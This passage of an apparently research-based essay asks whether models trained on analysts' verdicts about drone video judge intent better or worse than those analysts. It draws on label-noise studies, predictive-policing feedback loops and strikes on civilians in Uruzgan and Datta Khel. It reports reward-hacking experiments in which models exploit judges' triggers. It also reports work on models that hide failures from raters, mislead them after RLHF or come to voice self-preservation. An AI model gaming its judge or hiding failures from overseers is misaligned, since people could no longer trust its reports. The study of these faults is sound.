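|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

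Random weights beat the judges' weights in three rows and lost in two, while equal weights did best in every row. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them.

Getting the weights somewhat wrong may therefore do little damage to a model trained on analysts' verdicts. But for every equation in the table, someone had correctly identified which cues were good signs and which were bad. Suppose fighters in some district hide their rifles while village guards carry theirs openly. An analyst who treats a visible rifle as evidence of hostility then has the direction wrong, and an equation fitted to the analyst's verdicts will have it wrong every time.

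### How general the effect is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55. G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05, and the equations fitted to their judgements had an accuracy of 0.64. These figures are from a draft. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

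The 0.64 is a calculation from G and Re, not the result of testing the equations on new cases, and about four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments. The equations had their largest advantage when the truth was predictable and the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. Their advantage was smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves instead of receiving them as numbers, as an analyst must when deciding whether a grainy shape is a rifle.

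Later work found a smaller effect in realistic settings. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback and kept 52 tasks that resembled real decisions. The average gain was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts.

In the tasks closest to reading someone's intentions, the gain was about zero. Equations fitted to six polygraph examiners were 0.06 less accurate than the examiners at telling truthful people from liars. Equations fitted to people who forecast violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients ranged from 0.01 less accurate to 0.06 more accurate than the forecasters. The studies are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but they give no reason to expect a large improvement from modelling people who judge intent.

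Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test on bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and found that following it would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions, even though only the judges had seen the defendants in court. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they tended to do worse, so whatever they were reacting to seems to have been mostly noise.

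The study's best-known figures come from a different model, which was trained on what defendants did after judges released them. It could have cut crime (mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. An archive of analysts' verdicts doesn't record whether the verdicts were right, so it can only be used to train a model of the analysts' judgments.

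### The district with random errors

In the earlier example of a district with 100,000 people and 500 fighters, all 1,095 of the overseers' errors came from one misleading cue, regular visits to a compound with a fuel pump. Suppose instead that their errors are random. They miss each fighter with a probability of 0.20 and wrongly mark each of the other 99,500 people with a probability of 0.01, regardless of the person's behaviour. On average they still mark 400 fighters and 995 others, so their precision is still about 29 per cent.

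Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, give the simpler form that the earlier formula for labels takes when errors depend only on the truth. For people who share a set of cues x, it is

P(L = 1 | x) = f + (1 − f − m) · P(Y = 1 | x)

where f is the rate of false positives and m the rate of misses, both now the same for every x. In the district this is 0.01 + 0.79 · P(Y = 1 | x).

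Now suppose the video contains some combination of cues that every fighter shows and nobody else does, such as trips to a hidden weapons store. The model learns to give people with those cues a probability of 0.80 and everyone else 0.01. If it marks everyone above 0.5, it marks all 500 fighters and nobody else, even though 71 per cent of the marks in its training data were wrong.

The model can judge better than its overseers because it pools the verdicts on similar people, while an overseer judges them one at a time. If the archive contains five people who made such trips, the chance that most of their labels are right is 94 per cent. With fifteen people, it is 99.6 per cent.

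The cues still have to separate fighters from everyone else. If the archive records only who visits the compound, the 1,395 regular visitors include 400 fighters, and the model gives each visitor a probability of about 0.24 of being a fighter. A developer who knows the error rates can subtract 0.01, divide by 0.79 and recover the correct figure of 0.29. But neither this correction nor a million more labels would show which visitors are fighters.

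A developer who doesn't know the error rates can still rank people correctly as long as 1 − f − m is above zero, because people who are more likely to be fighters then get higher scores. The cut-off is less reliable, since a score of one half in this district corresponds to a true probability of 0.62.

A test on held-out labels would again hide the improvement. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes the same problem in hospital data. Random labelling errors increase a model's measured error without necessarily making the model worse, and they mean the model needs more data.

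### Experiments with noisy labels

Simulated judges are useful here because the experimenter knows the rule behind their noisy decisions. *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a paper by Rorer from the early 1970s, describes a computer programmed to imitate judges with 11 different decision rules, including several that a medical school's admissions committee might use. Rorer's team added random error until two rounds of decisions by the same simulated judge correlated at only 0.60, and then fitted equations to the decisions.

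When a rule added up three cues with different weights, the equation's predictions correlated 0.99 with the error-free rule. When a rule multiplied two cues, the correlation was 0.88. An equation fitted to perfectly consistent decisions did no better on the multiplying rule, so the shortfall came from using a weighted sum, not from noise. Rorer expected real judges to benefit only if they had "some correct notion of what ought to be done".

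Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who each labelled half of 1,000 training examples. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found. The trained model's agreement with the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.58. In further simulations, the model could agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other if they relied on a variable missing from its input.

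This result shows that a model's performance can exceed the level of agreement between annotators, which developers often treat as the limit. It doesn't show that the model was closer to the truth, because Richie and colleagues scored it against the annotators' labels. In the basic simulation both annotators followed the same underlying rule, and the model would have scored just as well if that rule had been wrong.

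In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023) tried to compare readers who make random errors directly with biased readers. They trained neural networks on 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of whom had pneumonia. In some runs they flipped 5 to 25 per cent of the labels in both groups to represent random error. In others they flipped 10 to 50 per cent of the labels in one group only, to represent biased readers.

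The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random healthy one. An ordinary network scored between 65 and 79 per cent. A network with an extra penalty for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same image scored between 75 and 84 per cent. The kind of error made no significant difference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The "biased" readers mislabelled a random selection of images within one group, so their mistakes didn't follow anything visible in the images. A reader who always mistook a certain shadow for pneumonia would be a different problem, and Hibi and colleagues call a bias that all readers share "near impossible" to correct.

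They also conclude that the improved network usually outperformed individual readers, but this is hard to reconcile with their numbers. A reader who mislabels 5 per cent of each group has an AUC of 95 per cent, well above the network's best. The network could have outperformed its readers only at the higher error rates.

### Randomly reversed rewards

Reinforcement learning can also tolerate a lot of random error. Language models are often trained on mathematics using rewards from a program that checks each answer. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed these rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 per cent.

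The same factor, 1 − f − m, explains this. If 40 per cent of rewards are wrong in each direction, the factor is 0.2, so the average signal is a fifth as strong but still has the right sign. At 50 per cent the factor is zero, and in the experiment the model learned nothing.

Not every model is so robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, even though the factor was still 0.4, which in theory should only have slowed learning. The pattern of reversals also matters. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of 10 per cent of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points, while reversing up to 15 per cent of whole groups of answers to the same question lowered it by less than 2.

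Researchers chose all these errors at random. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors in a reward but not random ones, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

All the information about psychosis in Goldberg's equations came from the psychologists. A large language model may already contain more information about a task than its overseer has, even before it is trained on any labels. The labels might then only need to indicate which question people want answered, and errors in them would matter less.

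Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on the result. To score the larger model, they calculated

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "student" is the larger model's accuracy after this training and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the faulty labels did no harm.

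The supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4, both long since superseded. Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. On language tasks, this recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap in performance between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task most like training a reward model.

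In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) later proved that, for a class of regression problems, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the truth. If the student fits every label exactly, the guaranteed gain is zero, and the copying view applies again.

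Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because large models learn so much about people during pretraining. GPT-4's training data probably contained little about how GPT-2 goes wrong, whereas a current model's training data probably includes many reports that describe armed men on a border road as militants.

### When a model can improve on analysts

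A model can judge intent better than the analysts who labelled its data only if the recorded cues contain information about intent. The people the analysts most often mark as fighters must also be more likely to be fighters, and the analysts' lapses must not depend on the cues. The archive must contain enough similar cases for those lapses to cancel out, and the model must not memorise individual labels.

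An agency could check part of this without knowing who was a fighter. It could show analysts the same clips twice, some weeks apart, and count how often they change their verdicts. Frequent changes would mean there is plenty of inconsistency for a model to remove. The agency could also calculate Rs from the archive alone, since it depends only on the cues and the verdicts. To calculate G, it would need the truth about a reasonable sample of the people watched. Without that sample, the agency could establish that a model would be more consistent than its analysts, but not whether it would be right more often.

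## The view that the model ends up worse than its overseers

A model can be more consistent than the analysts who labelled its data and still be less accurate than they are. Training for reward may steer it towards the cases its judge gets wrong. Its output may determine which cases people label next. Or the analysts may have used knowledge that nobody recorded with the clips.

A classifier trained on stored clips can't exploit its overseers' mistakes, because it doesn't produce the cases they judge. Imitation alone therefore exposes a model only to feedback and lost context. A model can exploit those mistakes when developers train it to produce something, such as a written assessment of a convoy, and reward it whenever a judge approves.

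### Rewarding the wrong word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models with a judge whose mistakes they had chosen themselves. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems, and a checking program gave every answer a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then compared the four rewards for each problem:

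A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Answers with a positive A become more likely, and answers with a negative A become less likely.

The researchers knew the right answer to every sum, so they could start with a perfect checker and add one kind of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of new problems that two of the models answered correctly.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
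|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
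| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, although when the checker randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model finished well below its score with an error-free checker. Accuracy improved and then stalled when the checker accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", and it collapsed when the checker accepted "python".

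The formula for A explains the plateau. Suppose the model writes one correct answer, one wrong answer that begins with "Certainly" and two other wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A is +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Training therefore reinforces "Certainly" as much as correct arithmetic. Once every answer contains the word, all four rewards are 1 and equal the mean. The rewards no longer distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect arithmetic, so accuracy stops rising.

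Rewarding the word "Python" did more damage because models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such output was −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637. These answers all earned full reward, so training replaced the step-by-step working that had been producing correct answers.

Qwen ended up far worse than its checker. A checker that accepts "python" can misjudge only incorrect answers, so it would have misjudged at most 14.4 per cent of the answers from the cleanly trained Qwen. The model trained against that checker got 99.4 per cent of its sums wrong.

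### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues found that a developer can't avoid this by measuring the checker's error rate before training, because they can't tell from the initial rate which behaviour the errors will reinforce. The researchers measured that with a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage a perfect checker would have given to answers containing a particular trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

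They then trained OLMo many more times, wrongly rewarding a different three-word phrase each time. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

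"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so the checker started with roughly the same error rate for both. But "to the result" usually appeared in sound working, whereas "reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was so rare that it disappeared before the false rewards could reinforce it.

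Reducing the number of errors can make the outcome worse. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

At the other extreme, one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

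Suppose analysts approve any assessment that mentions rifles. A model trained on their approval will learn to mention rifles, but the damage depends on what else those assessments have in common. If they usually describe the video carefully, the model's performance may stop improving at a tolerable level, but it will learn to guess if most of them are guesses.

### Errors that a model cannot exploit

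Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, but judges can also have exploitable errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi's review of faulty reward signals describes an experiment in which the judge was a language model that tended to accept answers with a promising opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

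It doesn't follow that every systematic error will ruin a model. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Many errors fail this test:

- In one study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models never exploited two of them.
- Faulty software tests that accepted some incorrect programs inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems. The errors also didn't become more common over 800 training steps.
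- When Egashira and colleagues accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, most models never learned to hit the range reliably.
- A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the faulty rule had no effect on it.
- When the rule for "python" applied only half the time, training was almost normal.

An overseer's error can also depend on the case instead of on the model's output. If analysts wrongly read every convoy on a certain road as hostile, a model that writes assessments can't choose which road the next convoy takes, so it will learn to copy the error and call those convoys hostile. Such errors can still make the model worse. In one set of experiments, training on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered its average mathematics score by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by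 9.8 points when all were.

This is a strong reply to the claim that training for reward always ends badly, but it doesn't help a developer much in advance. Whether a model can reach a trigger depends on both the model and the judge, and a better model may find one that its predecessor missed. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge.

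### Judges who see only part of what happened

The judges in these experiments were programs or other models. Two studies from 2024 examined what happens when the judges are people who can't check everything.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) imagines an assistant that installs software while a person rates its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. An empty log might then mean that it never tried to install the software, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

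Suppose the rater gives −5 for a visible failure, −6 for a hidden one and 0 for not trying. If the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability p, and otherwise means the model didn't try, the log's expected score is −6p. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than showing it whenever p is below 5/6, even though the rater considers hiding worse.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a model scores higher by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite problem is overjustification, where a model gives up something of real value to reassure a sceptical rater, for example by filling the log with detail the rater doesn't want. They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, any behaviour that training on the ratings favours over a truly better one must involve at least one of these faults.

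They also tried telling the training algorithm what the rater could see and would believe. In three of four simulated cases, the model then learned the best behaviour. In practice, someone would have to know what each rater believes when they see an empty log. Likewise, if a system chose which minutes of drone video an analyst watches, its developer would need to know what analysts assume about the minutes they don't see.

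In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a model's answers before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model fitted to human judgements). Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but the raters accepted more of their wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model for the reading task, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled the raters far less.

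These figures now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of the result. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. Wen defends the setup as realistic, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people and that this has happened in practice, but there is no trustworthy estimate of the extent to which ordinary training does this.

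### When the raters are right

Training can amplify a fault even if the raters make no mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) taught a model to respond to certain questions with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word "AI", while in just 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. Training the model further on these preferences raised the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4 to 100 per cent. The same method, using only a reward model to pick the best of several answers, also made the model more likely to make sexist claims, praise particular brands and express a wish for self-preservation.

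Given two answers with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. The problem was that the label recorded which answer was better but not why, and the reward model therefore treated the word as part of what made an answer good. When Hahm and colleagues removed the difference in quality, mentions of "AI" no longer increased.

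The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. The faulty preferences had a weaker effect on models without this link. In two such models, mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent.

### When flagged cases become the next labels

A model that only imitates can also get worse if its output determines where people look next. Predictive policing is the standard example. The software learns from records of past crimes and recommends where to send officers, who then add whatever they find to the records.

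Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other parts of the city, but the estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on the police records and found that its predictions would have exposed black residents to extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed these extra crimes back in, the algorithm's predicted risk of crime in those places steadily rose.

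This was a simulation, and as The Markup (2021) pointed out, it did not use predictions that PredPol had given to police. It shows how the loop could work but does not measure how much the loop distorted policing in Oakland.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. Each day, one officer visits area A or area B, choosing at random with probability proportional to the crimes already on record in each area. Every visit has a fixed chance of turning up a crime, which the officer adds to the record.

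Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on any day in either area, but past patrols have left 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B. Over roughly the next 1,000 days, the officer spends 600 days in A and finds 60 crimes, and spends 400 in B and finds 40. The record is now 120 to 80, which appears to confirm that A has more crime. Chance shifts the split a little, but nothing pulls it towards the correct value of 50:50. In the long run it settles at a random value whose likely range depends only on the starting counts, here usually between 50 and 70 per cent for A.

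Ensign and colleagues proved that if the chance is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. A fair split would send 52 per cent of patrols there. The result is less alarming because, with so small a difference, the shift is very slow. Starting from equal records, and ignoring random variation, B's share of patrols reaches two-thirds only after A's record has grown about a thousandfold. Larger differences speed up the shift. In a simulation based on Oakland's two busiest areas, with old records gradually dropping out, nearly all patrols went to one area within 1,000 days, although its estimated drug use justified only 57 per cent.

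Evidence from outside the loop slows it. If residents report crimes accurately in both areas, and their reports count as much as the crimes officers find, the 10 and 11 per cent example settles with about 54 per cent of patrols in B.

The police can also correct the officers' finds. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each find with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. In the equal-crime example, the police would keep 40 per cent of the 60 finds in A and 60 per cent of the 40 finds in B, leaving 24 from each area.

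Surveillance for hostile intent has an additional problem, because analysts record verdicts rather than confirmed crimes. Suppose two valleys contain no fighters, and analysts wrongly mark 1 per cent of the people they watch as hostile. If drones watch 6,000 people in one valley and 4,000 in the other, the analysts will mark 60 and 40. A system that counts these marks will rate the first valley as more dangerous, and an agency that follows it will send the drones back there. Ensign's correction would make the counts equal, but both valleys would still have a record of hostile activity.

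A model that learned what fraction of the people they watched the analysts flagged would rate the two valleys equally and avoid this loop. It would need records of the people analysts watched but did not flag, and an agency that keeps only its flagged cases does not have them.

The same practice hides the fighters the model misses. If analysts review only what it flags, they never label those fighters, so retraining can't correct the mistakes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* of a similar problem in language-model training, where a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

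### Knowledge that never enters the record

The police model of Ensign and colleagues keeps only a count of crimes, while PredPol's algorithm used the type, place and time of each one. Neither records why an officer was on a particular street or why the officer stopped someone, though an experienced colleague reading the crime report might know both.

Analysts, too, use information that the stored clip leaves out. Let z stand for this extra knowledge, such as an intercepted call or familiarity with a local festival, and let x again be the recorded cues. A model that sees only x learns an average over everything the analysts might have known:

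P(L = 1 | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(L = 1 | x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z.

Suppose 100 convoys look the same on video and 20 of them are hostile. Analysts who can also listen to the drivers' radio label 18 of the 20 as hostile, along with 4 of the other 80, so they make 6 mistakes. The archive stores the video and the labels but not the radio traffic. A model trained on it gives every convoy a 0.22 probability of being hostile, because 22 of the 100 are labelled hostile. If it flags only convoys above 0.5, it misses all 20 hostile ones. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 0.2, it flags all 100 and is wrong about 80. At either cut-off the model makes more mistakes than the analysts, even though 94 of its 100 training labels are correct.

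In the lens model equation, this kind of knowledge contributes to C. It may be one reason the polygraph examiners were more accurate than the equations fitted to them.

But extra knowledge doesn't always help. Seeing defendants in court did not make New York's bail judges better than the model of their decisions. The loss therefore depends on what the overseers knew. A driver's radio message about where a convoy is going is much better evidence of its purpose than a defendant's manner in court is of whether he will come back for trial.

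## Documented strikes on people whose behaviour was misread

In February 2010, American troops in Afghanistan had drone video and intercepted radio messages, and they attacked a convoy of civilians partly because of the messages. Information beyond the video can therefore mislead analysts as well as help them. The military later released almost its entire record of that attack, and several other strikes have also left enough evidence to compare what the overseers saw with what was true.

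If overseers' mistakes are systematic rather than random, the same cues should recur across these cases, even though different crews and agencies were watching different countries years apart.

### The Uruzgan convoy, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February, helicopters landed a 12-man US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020), an essay that draws on the Army's investigation, describes how the team overheard Taliban fighters calling for reinforcements and then saw headlights flashing to the north. A gunship's crew found vehicles there, five or six kilometres away, but the infrared sensors showed the passengers only as "hot spots".

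The air controller, who relayed messages between the team's commander and the aircraft, replied immediately that the vehicles were "bad". Nine minutes later he cited "tactical maneuvering", although no one had seen the vehicles do anything but drive in the general direction of Khod.

The crew of a Predator drone, sitting at an air base in Nevada, took over the watch. Image analysts in Florida followed the same video and typed what they saw into a chat. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the crew's interpretations from the transcript:

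- The passengers had cold patches on their chests in infrared. The pilot said that local men wrapped things in their clothes to stop anyone identifying them.
- A third vehicle joined the other two. The group became a "convoy" and a gathering of forces.
- Two figures seemed to struggle in the back of a truck. The pilot reported a possible use of human shields, a minute after the analysts had described a man helping a child into another vehicle.
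- The passengers stopped to pray at dawn. The sensor operator took this as typical of the Taliban.
- The passengers got out without rifles. The crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles.

Even orderly driving counted against the convoy. The pilot told investigators that "tactical movement" meant not moving in the random way he would expect of normal civilians.

The crew and the analysts both reported a possible rifle at 5.34 a.m. and eventually agreed on three. According to Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the passengers had no weapons. The two groups' agreement was weak evidence because they were looking at the same poor picture. Chew and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the case, and adding annotators can't average it out.

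The crew and the analysts disagreed about whether children were present. The analysts reported one child at 5.36 and two at 5.38. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out so early, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot relayed the sighting as two "possible" children. When the air controller later asked how old they were, the crew answered "early teens" without consulting the analysts, who then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. A developer who kept only the final entry would therefore have the label "adolescent" for figures the analysts first called children.

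Shortly before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far from American troops to be flanking them. The crew never passed this on to the controller, who had suggested that the vehicles might be flanking the team or avoiding it. When investigators later asked him whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said it could have "travelled north".

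Driving towards Khod had looked like an attack, and driving away from it looked like a flanking manoeuvre. Rifles pointed to fighters, and so did the absence of rifles. Evidence can't work like this. If H is the hypothesis that the convoy is hostile and E is an observation, such as a turn towards the village, then

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E).

An observer's probability before looking is an average of the two probabilities they could hold afterwards, so if seeing a behaviour would raise it, not seeing that behaviour must lower it. Suppose an observer thinks the convoy is 50 per cent likely to be hostile and equally likely to approach or leave. If seeing it approach would raise the probability of hostility to 70 per cent, seeing it leave must lower it to 30 per cent.

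Some of the people watching drew the opposite conclusion. At the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He thought a few rifles proved little in a country where everybody had a weapon, and the likely presence of children worried him. Officers there decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The commander at Khod didn't know about this plan and had concluded from new radio intercepts that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement. A colonel at another headquarters was pressing for a strike because of the convoy's "pattern of life". He believed the convoy was still approaching Khod, but he hadn't consulted a map.

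At 8.46, two helicopters fired on all three vehicles. By then the convoy was much further from Khod than when the gunship had found it; estimates range from 11 to 21 kilometres. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

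The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had long persecuted. CP24 reported that they were going to Kandahar province to look for work. Holder explains that they were travelling together and in the dark for safety, because they knew they would be crossing Taliban territory. The crew had taken these precautions as signs that the passengers were Taliban.

The US investigation put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 wounded, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child, according to Stars and Stripes. The drone's video showed women and children at the scene, but the command posts were slow to report that civilians had probably died. A surgeon treating the survivors reported it some 12 hours later.

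The Army's investigation began the next day. The military published its main findings 14 weeks after the attack in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010), which blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and poor analysis at the command posts. Cloud, Moore and Welsh published the crew's own words in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* in April 2011, after a freedom of information request. The full investigation was released about a year later.

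Major General Timothy McHale, who led that investigation, listed "ill-defined terminology" among the causes. He recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it implied that every man was a combatant. Such terms matter for training labels because a model that learns from a chat log also learns its vocabulary. A second investigation, by the Air Force, found that McHale had overstated the crew's role. Holder similarly warns that readers of the vivid transcript are tempted to blame a few individuals for a large organisation's failure.

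The people who got it wrong did not judge independently. The controller had called the vehicles bad before the drone crew saw them, the crew adopted his phrase "tactical movement", and the commander relied on what the crew sent back, so their three opinions may amount to little more than one. The analysts and the lawyer had more distance from the fighting and did better, which suggests that part of the error came from the observers' circumstances rather than the video.

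### The meeting at Datta Khel, March 2011

On 17 March 2011, about 40 men met at a bus depot in Datta Khel, in the Pakistani district of North Waziristan, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Tribal elders, government officials and local police attended, according to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes. The men sat in two circles about 12 feet apart. Around 10.45 a.m., a missile from a CIA drone hit one circle, and at least one more hit the other. The regional military commander later said that the army had known about the meeting for ten days.

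The CIA has released no video or transcript, so the only accounts of what its analysts saw come from anonymous officials. One told reporters that the men "weren't gathering for a bake sale". Another described a large group of heavily armed men, some with clear connections to al-Qaeda, and said all of them had acted "in a manner consistent with" al-Qaeda-linked militants. HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech* treats this wording as evidence that the attack was a signature strike. Shah, a journalist who grew up in Waziristan, also calls it one.

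The meeting did include some Taliban. After interviewing villagers, the Associated Press counted 42 dead: four Taliban, six tribal policemen and 32 other tribesmen (*AP investigation of US drone strikes in Pakistan*, 2012). Taliban sources claimed that 26 people died, 12 of them Taliban, while a Pakistani official record listed 41 dead, all feared to be local tribesmen.

The cues may have been accurate. The tribal police are an armed force, so there were weapons, and there were militants in the group. The analysts apparently misjudged how much this revealed about everyone else. Shah explains that the Taliban controlled much of Waziristan and had taken over policing and justice. The two sides in the mining dispute had first gone to the Taliban, who referred them to the elders. A man with a grievance in Datta Khel would have found it hard to avoid meeting militants, just as the residents of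 the imaginary district couldn't buy fuel without visiting the fighters' compound.

Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief all publicly condemned the strike. The Associated Press published its findings 11 months later, and journalists published the official Pakistani record in January 2014. Airwars reports that the CIA continued to deny any civilian deaths, but Shah wrote in 2012 that US officials had since acknowledged some. Shah doesn't name these officials, so it isn't clear whether anyone changed the original label.

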